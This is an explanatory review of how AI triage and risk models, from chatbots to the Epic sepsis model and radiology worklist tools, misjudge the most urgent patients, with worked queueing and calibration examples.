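*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) examined this using a screening test for cognitive impairment. Patients draw a clock showing 11:10, and a rater scores the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The study used 597 drawings, about 100 for each score. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that should have scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that should have scored 5. Yet 92% of its scores were within one point of the correct one, so an evaluator who allowed a one-point margin would have missed the problem. The best model trained on clock drawings did about as well by that measure (91%).

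Adding 30 scored examples to the prompt, five for each score, raised GPT-5's accuracy on drawings that deserved a 5 from 22% to 52%. For drawings that deserved a 0, which come from the most impaired patients, accuracy rose only from 35% to 41%. Removing the medical terms, in case they were making the model cautious, lowered accuracy on the 5s to 5%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that language models may learn to avoid extreme ratings from the people who rate their answers during training, but they didn't test this. They also argue that GPT-5 can recognise extreme drawings but avoids giving them extreme scores. Its scores at the low end support this, since it gave 35% of the drawings that deserved a 0 that score and gave a 0 to only 2% of those that deserved a 1. But at the high end, 26 of the drawings it scored 5 deserved a 4 and only 22 deserved a 5, so it apparently couldn't distinguish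 the two groups.

Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in emergency records. In *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, they report that GPT-4o gave real patients the most urgent of five levels less often than the nurses who had triaged them. They warn that the nurses' labels can also be wrong, so the model's errors may not explain the whole difference.

A model can also under-triage emergencies because it rates cases too low across most of the scale, rather than because it pulls them toward the middle. In the Nigerian fever test by Gabriel and Olawuyi, Llama 3.1 8B moved 77 of 100 emergencies down a level, but it also moved 29 of the 60 middle cases down and only 2 of the 40 mildest cases up. Shrinkage would have raised the mildest cases too, so these results suggest a misplaced threshold. The psychiatric chatbots, by contrast, mostly rated cases too high. A preference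 for the middle therefore seems to depend on the model and the task.

### Treatment that hides the danger

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One of the models learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A tool that sent asthma patients home because of this rule would have deprived them of the care that lowered their risk.

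The researchers noticed the problem because they could read the rule. The most accurate model was a neural network, which they couldn't inspect this way, so they decided it was too risky to use on patients. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate model that was still readable, found the asthma effect again and showed that an expert could remove it by hand.

Ordinary testing doesn't reveal this error, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die with ordinary care, but the hospital gives them intensive care and 5% die. Among other pneumonia patients, 10% die. A model trained on the hospital's records will learn 5% for patients with asthma and 10% for the rest. Both figures are correct under the usual treatment, so the model will be well calibrated on new records from the same hospital. But someone deciding whether a patient with asthma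 needs intensive care has to know the 20% figure, which isn't in the data. More records can reduce excessive shrinkage, but here they would only make the 5% estimate more precise.

A model may be misjudging risk if a feature that doctors know to be dangerous lowers its prediction, especially if patients with that feature get more treatment than others. Comparing treated and untreated patients can help, although the untreated ones may already have been healthier. In the pneumonia case, the explanation is based on what doctors knew about asthma and hospital practice. Nobody tested it by withholding intensive care, because that would have endangered patients.

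The same thing can happen outside medicine. If operators at a plant always respond to a certain alarm in time, few accidents will follow it, and a model trained on the plant's records may treat the alarm as harmless.

### Dangerous subgroups inside broad classes

A single label such as "lung cancer" or "fracture" covers cases that look very different. If a model does well on the common kinds and badly on a dangerous one, its average performance across the whole class can hide the failure. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues call this problem *hidden stratification* in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019).

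Their most worrying example is pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and can make it collapse. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. A radiologist reviewing a chest X-ray model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The researchers then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not.

| Pneumothorax cases | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
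|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain (80%) | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain (20%) | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The AUROC across all cases was 0.87. Patients without a chest drain most need the model, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually benign. Treatment misleads the model here too, but differently than in the pneumonia data. It adds an object to the image, the drain, which the model can apparently recognise in place of the disease. The label is unchanged, since both groups have a pneumothorax.

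The study measured the gap in performance but did not test whether removing the drains from the images changed the scores. The drain's role is therefore an inference, and cases without one might also be harder to see for other reasons.

A model for hip fractures had a milder version of the problem. Its AUROC was 0.994, and it found 98.1% of 643 fractures. But it found only 91.1% of cervical fractures, which cross the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% of subtle fractures. These percentages imply that about 7 of the roughly 12 missed fractures were cervical, although cervical fractures made up only an eighth of the total.

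A model can do worse on a common subgroup than on a rare one. In a set of limb X-rays with the single label "abnormal", the model's AUROC was 0.98 for metal implants, which made up 11% of the abnormal cases, but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, which made up 43%. The signs of degenerative joint disease are subtle, and the original labels had missed many of the cases.

An evaluator can distinguish a hidden subgroup from shrinkage by comparing cases of equal severity. Shrinkage affects all severe cases for which the model has equally little information. With a hidden subgroup, the model detects one kind of emergency but misses another that is just as serious.

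This comparison requires someone to know which subgroups to look for. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that failures don't always correspond to recorded patient details, and that training methods designed to protect the worst-served group usually require developers to specify the groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to find subgroups automatically by clustering images that the model represented in similar ways. On the chest X-rays, 17% of pneumothorax cases in a cluster with many errors had drains, compared with 84% in a cluster with few errors. On the limb X-rays, the clusters hardly separated the known subgroups.

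Some apparent subgroups result from how the reference label is defined. Wyatt and colleagues found that the department a patient was referred to was the feature most strongly associated with under-triage at both Norwegian hospitals, but their definition of severe illness may partly explain this.

### An absent textbook sign

Doctors recognise many emergencies by characteristic signs, such as being too breathless to finish a sentence. A patient can be in danger without showing these signs, but several chatbots seem to have treated their absence as proof that the patient was safe.

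ChatGPT Health's explanations for the asthma patient did this with the patient's ability to speak in full sentences. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* quotes five of them, and all five also mention that the patient isn't using the extra muscles people need when breathing becomes very hard. One calls the combination "reassuring". The explanations for the five DKA misses similarly mention that the patient is alert, can keep down sips of fluid, or has normal potassium and creatinine (a measure of kidney function).

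These observations are relevant, but they don't rule out an emergency. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of an emergency based on other symptoms, and lacks a sign that is absent in 40% of emergencies and 95% of other cases. The sign's absence multiplies the odds of an emergency by 0.40/0.95, or 0.42, which lowers the chance from 30% to 15%. A service that considers a missed emergency 10 times as bad as an unnecessary referral should still refer this patient, because its threshold for referral is 9%.

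The explanations in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* followed the same pattern. In 20 of the 23 missed emergencies, the chatbot described a serious decline or continuing harm but still chose slower care. One patient was a single parent whose depression had left three young children without enough food or safe supervision. The chatbot gave more weight to the parent's lack of intent to self-harm. For the patient with dementia and delirium, one explanation cited the absence of a stroke or chest pain.

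These explanations are weak evidence about what caused the errors, because a language model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its answer. A direct test, which neither study ran, would change only the sign and keep the rest of the case the same. If ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency room for the asthma patient once the remark about full sentences was deleted, that remark would be responsible for the error.

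*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on conversations between a triage nurse and a patient. The models saw each conversation in stages and were asked to choose one of five urgency levels. Most answers fell in the second and third most urgent levels, and every model under-triaged the most urgent patients at every stage. Deleting the opening exchange, in which the patient states the main complaint, changed the models' agreement with the correct levels, while deleting later parts of the conversation made almost no difference.

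The later parts of the conversations did contain useful information. Three emergency clinicians who could choose when to decide usually waited for more of the conversation. Their agreement with the correct levels was between 0.89 and 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The best model reached 0.295 on the same 50 conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were also asked to list danger signs from the later parts. On average, both models listed 3.8 of the same signs per conversation for the most urgent patients and 1.8 for the least urgent. Yet in the four open models, the probability of the correct level typically fell by a factor of two to six as the conversation went on.

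Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models extract the evidence but fail to combine it into a decision. This fits the explanations from ChatGPT Health and the psychiatric chatbots, which often described the danger and then recommended slower care. The open models could also roughly reconstruct the main complaint from the later parts of the conversation alone, even as the probability they gave to the correct urgency level fell. However, the researchers didn't ask them to list danger signs. A language model wrote most of the conversations, but the models relied on the opening exchange in the same way in 50 others that clinicians wrote. Both sets are less realistic at the most urgent level, which is for people who need immediate life-saving treatment. Many of them couldn't manage a conversation of about 20 turns, and answering every question may itself make a patient look less ill.

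### Missing, saturated and out-of-range inputs

A model can also misjudge an extreme case because the extreme value never reaches it. For example, if a pressure gauge can't read above 10 bar and the pressure rises from 9 to 12 bar in steps of 1, the gauge will read 9, 10, 10 and 10. A model that detects rapid changes will then treat the pressure as steady just as it becomes dangerous.

Missing values can have the same effect. A fingertip oxygen sensor may fail on a patient with very poor circulation. If the software replaces the missing reading with the average for all patients, someone in shock will appear to have normal oxygen. Software that rejects implausible values can also suppress a real warning, as when an airliner's stall warning stops because the system treats the readings as invalid.

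Different types of models make different errors on values outside the training range. If the highest heart rate in the training data was 150, a random forest will treat a rate of 190 like one of 150, because it can only average outcomes from that data. A linear model will extend its straight line to 190 and may overestimate or underestimate the risk.

Developers sometimes add a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), such detectors work well on obviously unusual images but can miss subtle differences in how a hospital takes its X-rays, even when those differences make a model less accurate.

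An evaluator can test for this cause fairly easily by taking a severe case that the model ranks correctly, then deleting a reading, capping it or replacing it with the average. If the model then ranks the case as less urgent, the altered input is responsible, because the patient's condition hasn't changed.

It is less clear how much these faults contribute to missed emergencies in practice. Lee, Shang and colleagues studied a related problem by training models on 689 patients from one Korean hospital and testing them on 580 from another. BioBERT, a small language model trained on medical text, had an agreement score of only 0.07 with the experts' urgency levels. It had scored 0.50 on American records, where the training and test patients came from the same source. But the American training set had 10,000 patients, so the smaller Korean one may explain much of the drop. The scores also combine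 all levels of urgency, so they don't show whether the model did worse on the most urgent patients than on the rest.

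## Waiting lists ordered by a model

When a model's scores set the order of a waiting list, one case can move up only if others move down. An emergency that the model scores too low may therefore wait longer than it would without the model. Researchers have studied this mostly in radiology, where AI tools move suspicious scans up the *worklist*, the queue of scans waiting for a radiologist. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 87 such tools, according to *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025).

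### Thirty scans and one radiologist

Suppose 30 scans are waiting for one radiologist, who needs 10 minutes for each. A tool has flagged six of them as urgent. The scan that arrived first is also urgent, but the tool missed it. The radiologist would have opened that scan immediately if working in order of arrival, but now reads the six flagged scans first, so the missed patient waits an hour.

New flagged scans make the missed patient wait longer. If one arrives every 50 minutes, they take up a fifth of the radiologist's time, and the average wait is 60/0.8 = 75 minutes. If one arrives every 20 minutes, they take up half of it, and the average wait is 60/0.5 = 120 minutes.

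Each scan takes equally long to read, so the average wait for the original 30 is 145 minutes in any order. The tool only changes which patients wait longer. A missed emergency loses time only to flagged scans that arrived after it. Had the missed scan arrived last, it would have waited 290 minutes with or without the tool, because the other 29 were already ahead of it.

### Which case to serve first

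The classical priority rule, the *cμ rule* (pronounced "c-mu"), is to start with the case that has the highest value of c times μ. Here c is the harm done by each minute of delay, and μ is the service rate, the number of such cases one person can handle per minute.

The reason is easiest to see with two cases, A and B, that take s_A and s_B minutes. If A goes first, B waits s_A minutes at a cost of c_B × s_A. If B goes first, A waits at a cost of c_A × s_B. So A should go first if

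c_B × s_A < c_A × s_B, which is the same as c_A / s_A > c_B / s_B,

and 1/s is the service rate. The more urgent case doesn't always win. A scan with a delay cost of 6 per minute that takes 30 minutes to read has a product of 0.2. One with a delay cost of 3 that takes 10 minutes has 0.3 and should go first, because it holds up the other scan only briefly (a cost of 60, against 90 the other way round). In the generalised form of the rule, which *Asymptotic optimality of the generalized cμ rule under model uncertainty* (2020) sets out, c is a marginal cost that can rise as delay builds up.

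A triage tool can only estimate whether a case is urgent, so the delay cost c has to be weighted by the probability p that it is. If delay doesn't harm non-urgent cases, the product becomes p × c × μ. The order of the list then depends on how probabilities from different tools compare, so ordering each type of scan correctly is no longer enough. In the next example, one tool ranks head scans and another ranks chest scans. Both order their own scans correctly, but the chest tool's probabilities are a quarter of what they should be.

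| Scan | Stated probability | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Head 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Chest 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Chest 2 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

If every scan takes 10 minutes and delay is equally harmful for all urgent patients, those patients wait an expected total of 37 minutes in the stated order and 23 minutes in the correct order, which puts both chest scans first. Testing each tool's discrimination separately would not reveal the problem. Both tools need to be calibrated before a hospital merges their lists.

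Many radiology tools give only a flag, with no probability. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, 2024) studies this situation, using online content moderation as its example. It proves that scheduling cases as if every label were correct is suboptimal. It proposes giving each label the average delay cost of the true classes, weighted by how often each class receives that label. It proves that this rule is the best possible in a very busy queue, provided that each further minute of waiting adds more to the delay cost than the last. It also finds that a more accurate classifier doesn't necessarily reduce the delay cost.

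For a simple flag, the weight is the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct. Mastrianni and colleagues at the FDA simulate one tool for strokes caused by a blocked large artery and another for subdural haemorrhage, a bleed between the brain and the skull. Given their figures for accuracy and prevalence, about 61% of stroke flags and 79% of haemorrhage flags are correct. One of their two protocols always puts stroke flags first. Under the weighted rule, this order is right only if a minute's delay harms a stroke patient at least 1.3 times as much as a patient with a subdural haemorrhage, assuming equal reading times.

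### How much longer missed cases wait

An earlier FDA model estimates the average effect on patients who have the disease. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, split these patients into those the tool flags and those it misses:

average wait = sensitivity × wait of flagged scans + (1 − sensitivity) × wait of unflagged scans.

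In their main example, one radiologist takes 10 minutes per scan on average and interrupts any unflagged scan when a flagged one arrives. One patient in ten has the disease. The tool has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 12%, so it flags about a fifth of all scans. The model's formulas give these average waits in minutes, including interruptions:

| Share of time the radiologist is busy | No tool | Flagged scan | Missed emergency |
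|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 1 | 12 |
| 80% | 40 | 2 | 50 |
| 95% | 190 | 2 | 238 |

At 80%, patients with the disease save about 36 minutes on average. Of every 20, 19 save 38 minutes and one waits 10 minutes longer. A patient the tool misses waits up to a quarter longer than with no tool, which matters little in a quiet clinic but adds 48 minutes in a very busy one.

Lowering the threshold for a flag reduces the number of missed patients but makes each missed patient wait longer. If the tool flagged half of all scans, a missed emergency would wait 73 minutes instead of 50 at the 80% level. Flagged scans would also wait for one another. A tool that flagged every scan would restore the original order.

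### Turnaround times in real hospitals

Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, compared the model with hospital records. The records covered 11,252 chest scans from the University of Chicago, taken before and after the hospital began using a tool that flags pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung's arteries. During working hours, the average time from scan to first report for patients with an embolism fell by 22.2 minutes, from 68.9 to 46.7 (95% confidence interval for the reduction 5.9 to 38.6). The model had predicted a reduction of 29.6 minutes. On nights, weekends and holidays, the time fell by 2.8 minutes, which could easily be chance, compared with a predicted 2.1.

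The agreement is less impressive than it looks. The study had to exclude 5,327 scans, almost a third of the original set, because the recorded scan time was later than the report time. The predictions also assume three radiologists, while the department said it usually had three or four, and with four the predicted saving in working hours is close to zero. This sensitivity to staffing may explain why earlier studies of similar tools disagree. Of those reviewed in the paper, one found a significant saving of 12 minutes and another a non-significant saving of 7.

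The Chicago study gives no separate times for the embolisms that the tool missed, which would be about one in ten by the tool's published sensitivity. Being missed probably delayed these cases only a little, because the radiologists' list included many other kinds of examination and, by the researchers' figures, the tool flagged only about 0.5% of the total, compared with a fifth in the 2023 example.

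*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger saving in Singapore. Eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival and then, after a four-week break, reported the same X-rays in an order set by AI. The average turnaround fell from 876 to 82 minutes. But it fell by 89% even for normal X-rays, and reordering alone can't shorten everybody's wait. In the second session the radiologists also used AI to write their reports, which cut the median time per report from 2 minutes to about half a minute, and they had seen the X-rays before. The study also measured turnaround from the start of a reporting session, not from when the X-ray was taken. Reordering probably did help the 28 critical cases, whose turnaround fell from 81% of the overall average to 51%.

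The strongest evidence is the randomised trial LungIMPACT, which Woznitza, Smith and colleagues report in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*. It covered 93,326 chest X-rays at five NHS trusts in England. The trial's entry in the ISRCTN registry describes a design that switches immediate AI prioritisation on and off on randomly chosen days. The median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 to 34 hours, according to University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*. But Patient Safety Learning's *AI found to not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* reports that, for the 558 patients with lung cancer, the median time to diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

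The 13 hours saved are about 1% of the time to diagnosis. After the report, patients still waited for CT scans and clinic appointments, and the trial did not change those queues. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis* reports that the researchers advise against worklist prioritisation in this setting. The result is less relevant to a collapsed lung or a stroke, where treatment can begin soon after the report and 13 hours would matter a great deal.

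The UK government is paying to extend chest X-ray AI to every NHS trust in England by 2029. Its announcement, *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, says that radiologists now analyse scans in an average of 4 days, compared with 8 days "for the most complex cases previously". These figures are not comparable, because the first is an average for all scans and the second covers only the most complex. The announcement also describes the tools as a second pair of eyes, so any real gain may come from faster reading rather than from the order of the list.

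### Emergencies that no tool looks for

A tool can also delay emergencies that it was never designed to find. Mastrianni and colleagues added a third condition to their simulation, subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain). For the study, they ranked it as less urgent than a blocked artery but more urgent than a subdural haemorrhage. No tool was designed to detect it, so the two tools in the simulation moved most of these patients down the list, including behind patients with subdural haemorrhages.

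The subdural tool examines every plain CT scan of the head, and some of its false alarms are for patients with a subarachnoid haemorrhage. In the simulation, lowering the tool's specificity eventually turned these patients' average delay into a time saving. Evaluating each tool only on its own target disease would miss both the delay and the saving.

It matters less whether radiologists drop the scan they are reading when a flagged one arrives. In a fairly busy clinic, interrupting makes both the time savings and the delays about 25% larger than finishing the current scan first. The difference disappears when the clinic is very congested. All these results come from simulation, and the researchers say nobody has yet confirmed them with clinical data from several tools working together.

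### Longest waits and a maximum waiting time

Average waits can improve while the longest waits get longer. *Smart Chest X-ray Worklist Prioritization using Artificial Intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) measured both in a simulation of about a million chest X-rays, based on arrival and reporting times from a German university hospital. The simulation ranked eight findings by urgency, with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) as the most urgent.

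The researchers tried two settings for the AI. One limited false alarms to 5% for each finding and missed 18% of pneumothoraces. The other limited misses to 5% but raised many more false alarms. They also tested the first setting with a *maximum waiting time*, after which any X-ray moves to the front of the list. The table gives the time to a finished report in minutes.

| Order of the list | Pneumothorax, average | Pneumothorax, longest | Normal X-ray, average |
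|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80.1 | 890 | 80.2 |
| AI, few false alarms | 35.6 | 1,178 | 113.9 |
| AI, few misses | 36.7 | 1,293 | 101.8 |
| AI, few false alarms, maximum wait | 38.5 | 979 | 114.4 |
| Perfect classifier | 30.3 | 320 | 131.5 |

The AI more than halved the average turnaround for pneumothorax but lengthened the longest by almost five hours. Reducing the misses to 5% didn't shorten the longest turnaround, probably because the additional false alarms pushed the remaining missed patients further down the list. But each "longest" figure comes from a single X-ray among roughly 38,000 with a pneumothorax, so differences of an hour or two may be chance. The time within which 99% of patients had a report would be a steadier measure.

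Setting a maximum wait shortened the longest pneumothorax turnaround by 199 minutes and lengthened the average by 2.9 minutes. Baltruschat and colleagues conclude that it brings the longest turnaround back to the current standard. That is roughly true for pneumothorax, where the longest turnaround was 979 minutes, compared with 890 in order of arrival. For most of the other findings, it was still about 1,300 minutes, compared with just over 900 in order of arrival.

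The limit makes flagged patients wait longer. In the example of 30 scans, suppose the missed scan reaches its limit after another 40 minutes. The radiologist opens it then instead of after 60 minutes, and the last two flagged patients each wait 10 minutes longer. With a short limit and a long backlog, ordinary scans reach the limit too. If ten of them reach it together, the next flagged patient waits 100 minutes, because the software can't distinguish the missed emergency from the other overdue scans. If nearly every scan reaches the limit, the radiologist is again reading scans in order of arrival.

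In the 2023 FDA example, 47% of flagged patients have the disease, compared with 0.6% of unflagged ones. Under the weighted cμ rule, moving an overdue unflagged scan ahead of a flagged one therefore reduces expected harm only if another minute would hurt an overdue patient with the disease about 75 times as much as a flagged patient with the disease. This is possible when harm accelerates with time. If the harm per minute grows in proportion to the time already waited, an unflagged scan that has waited five hours ranks level with a flagged one that has waited four minutes. A gradual rule like this avoids the sudden jump in priority at a fixed limit, but somebody has to estimate how quickly delay becomes dangerous.

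The case for a limit is much stronger where no tool covers a common emergency. In the simulation with three conditions, about 8% of the unflagged plain head scans show a bleed, usually a subarachnoid haemorrhage, compared with about 80% of the flagged ones. The ratio is about 10 instead of 75, so a hospital could reasonably set a shorter limit for the unflagged plain head scans than for the rest of the list.

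## Risk scores and triage tools in hospitals

Hospital nurses already rank emergency patients by urgency within minutes of arrival, without any model. A new tool is useful only if it ranks patients better than the nurses do or helps them rank better. How accurately nurses appear to rank the sickest patients depends heavily on what counts as an error.

### How often nurses misjudge urgency

More than 70% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), in which a nurse assigns each patient a level from I (most urgent) to V. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) compared the nurses' levels with the care patients went on to receive in 5.3 million adult visits to 21 hospitals in Northern California. A patient belonged at level I if they had a life-saving intervention, such as a breathing tube or a transfer to intensive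 care, within an hour of arrival, and at level II if they had one later or needed certain emergency drugs. When clinicians reviewed 200 records by hand, they agreed with the levels computed by these rules 96% of the time.

The nurses over-triaged 28.9% of all patients and under-triaged only 3.3%. But under-triage was far more common among the critically ill.

| Patients | What counts as under-triage | Share under-triaged |
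|---|---|---|
| All visits | Any level below the computed one | 3.3% |
| Needed a critical intervention at any time | Level III or lower | 34.1% |
| Needed a life-saving intervention within an hour | Level II or lower | 60.9% |
| Needed a life-saving intervention within an hour | Level III or lower | 14.1% |

The last two rows describe the same roughly 28,400 patients. They make up about 0.5% of visits, so even a 61% error rate among them hardly affects the overall rate of 3.3%.

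Most of the under-triaged patients in this group got level II, which still puts them near the front of the queue. The nurses ranked 86% of these patients correctly if level II is good enough, but 39% if only level I counts. Using different rules for a tool and for nurses can make the tool look much better or worse than it is.

The 60.9% can't be compared with the 51.6% reported for ChatGPT Health, because the nurses were judged against the treatment patients later received, while ChatGPT Health was judged against physicians' reading of vignettes. Sax and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't fully account for patients who got worse unexpectedly after triage. Even an ideal nurse would under-triage some of these patients.

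The errors also vary in importance. About 12,000 of the 57,794 most serious under-triage errors involved level III patients who received concentrated glucose, the usual emergency treatment for very low blood sugar. More than half of them were taking insulin or a similar diabetes drug, so a simple flag in the record might have alerted the nurse. It is harder to excuse assigning level IV to some patients with strokes that needed clot-dissolving drugs, or level III to some with septic shock who needed a ventilator.

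The nurses assigned level I or II to 65.9% of patients who needed any critical intervention (their sensitivity) and to 16.6% of those who did not (their false-alarm rate). Given the number of patients at each level, these figures imply that about one in nine patients at levels I and II needed such an intervention. A tool that flags fewer patients can easily have a higher positive predictive value, so comparisons should include both sensitivity and false-alarm rate.

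There is also no single baseline for nurses, because under-triage rates differed threefold between the 21 hospitals. After adjustment for other characteristics, Black patients were 18.5% more likely than White patients to be under-triaged, and patients who had recently been in intensive care were 37% more likely than others. Nurses at 15 US emergency departments over-triaged 57.1% of children with behavioural symptoms and under-triaged 8.5%, according to HealthDay's *Over-, Undertriage in ED Common for Children With Behavioral Health Symptoms* (2026). The Californian study tested version 4 of the ESI, and version 5 came out in 2023.

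### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and it can kill within hours or days. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a model in 2018 that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from their record. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

The best-known test of the model was done at the University of Michigan. *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) covered 38,455 hospital stays and reported an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold within the range that Epic recommended, the model flagged 18% of stays but found only 33% of the patients with sepsis. Flagging 18% of stays at random would have found 18% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, and the researchers also found the model poorly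 calibrated.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests. One likely weakness was the model's use of antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alert that depends on the order comes too late to help.

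In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. To compare the sites fairly, they set the threshold at each one so that the model found 60% of the sepsis cases it was scored on.

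| Second version | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity (0–100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-alarm rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Sensitivity if the excluded cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

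The second version did better than the first at every site. The first version had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 and, at the same 60% sensitivity, a positive predictive value of 7% to 14%. At Michigan, the new version has to flag about 19% of patients to find 60% of the sepsis cases. In the 2021 test at the same university, the first version flagged 18% of patients and found 33% of the cases, although the two studies defined sepsis differently.

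Part of the improvement may come from the definition of sepsis used. Epic trained the second version to predict sepsis under the international consensus definition, Sepsis-3, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). Wong and colleagues scored both versions against that same definition, which also counts patients as having sepsis only if they had cultures taken and received antibiotics. If the staff and the model both overlooked a patient's sepsis, the patient counts as healthy and the model's failure to alert counts as correct.

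The last two rows of the table matter most for extreme cases. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour after arrival unless a blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. The researchers therefore left out patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up almost a third of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Some were presumably among the sickest, since they met the criteria on arrival or soon after. Staff may recognise many of them without help, but a hospital that expects the model to detect 60% of its sepsis patients will find that it detects between 42% and 54%.

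Different hospitals need very different thresholds, so Michigan would detect far fewer than 60% of its cases if it used Emory's. The scores are also unsafe to read as percentages. At Emory, only 25% of patients who reached a score of 37 developed sepsis, and at MetroHealth only 20% of those who reached 35 did. Wong and colleagues plotted calibration for each site in the supplement.

The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so the number of alerts depends on whether one counts patients or scores. If every score above the threshold counts as an alert, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours, or 4 to 8 for each one followed by sepsis at any later point in the stay. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduces the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones are false.

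The alerts may also come too late to change much. At Emory, half of the correct alerts came less than two hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. But when the researchers used only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, the new version still ranked patients fairly well (AUROC 0.80 to 0.90), while the original version did not.

The study doesn't separate septic shock from milder sepsis. Of the 7,401 patients with sepsis, 755 died in hospital, but the article doesn't report what share of them the model had flagged. That figure would be easy to calculate and more useful to a hospital than another AUROC, because a model with 60% sensitivity could have found nearly all of the patients who died or only a few.

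### Tools that advise the triage nurse

Other tools rank patients on arrival, before most test results are available. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, an economic evaluation published in 2026, covers one used in US emergency departments. The tool uses a patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, medical problems and means of arrival to predict critical care (death in hospital or admission to intensive care), emergency surgery and hospital admission. It then recommends an acuity level from 1 to 5, with a short explanation, and the nurse can accept or ignore it.

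A high enough probability of critical care or emergency surgery triggers level 1 or 2. For everyone else, the probability of admission decides between levels 3, 4 and 5. A patient whose risk of critical care falls just below the threshold therefore gets level 3 at best, however likely admission is. Errors in the probabilities of critical care and emergency surgery are much more dangerous than errors in the probability of admission, so good average calibration across all three would not be enough. The calibration of the first two needs checking near the thresholds for levels 1 and 2.

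The definition of critical care also has no time limit. A patient who dies after three weeks in hospital counts the same as one who needs a ventilator ten minutes after arrival, although only the second needs to be seen immediately. A model could therefore predict this outcome well and still rank urgency poorly.

How much such a tool helps depends on whether it catches the patients the nurse misses. Suppose the nurse and the tool each miss 34% of critically ill patients, and the nurse always accepts the tool's recommendation when it assigns a higher urgency level. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss only about 12% of critically ill patients. If they miss the same patients, the tool adds nothing. This is a real possibility because both use the same vital signs and complaint. Comparing their sensitivities wouldn't distinguish the two cases, so an evaluator needs to count the critically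 ill patients whom the nurse missed and the tool caught.

According to a review of 27 studies in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, AI models could prevent 12 to 38 missed cases of critical illness per 10,000 emergency visits, but could also cause 45 to 120 more false escalations (Yesil, 2026, *AI Triage Catches Deterioration But Triggers False Alarms*). These figures come from modelling, not from counts in hospitals that used the tools.

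If the low ends of the two ranges correspond to each other, and the high ends do too, there are three or four false escalations for each additional critical patient found. Otherwise, the number could be anywhere from about 1 to 10. By the cost formula for thresholds, this tradeoff is worthwhile if missing a critical patient is worse than making that many false escalations, and few hospitals would deny that it is. It is harder to know whether staff would keep responding to the alerts.

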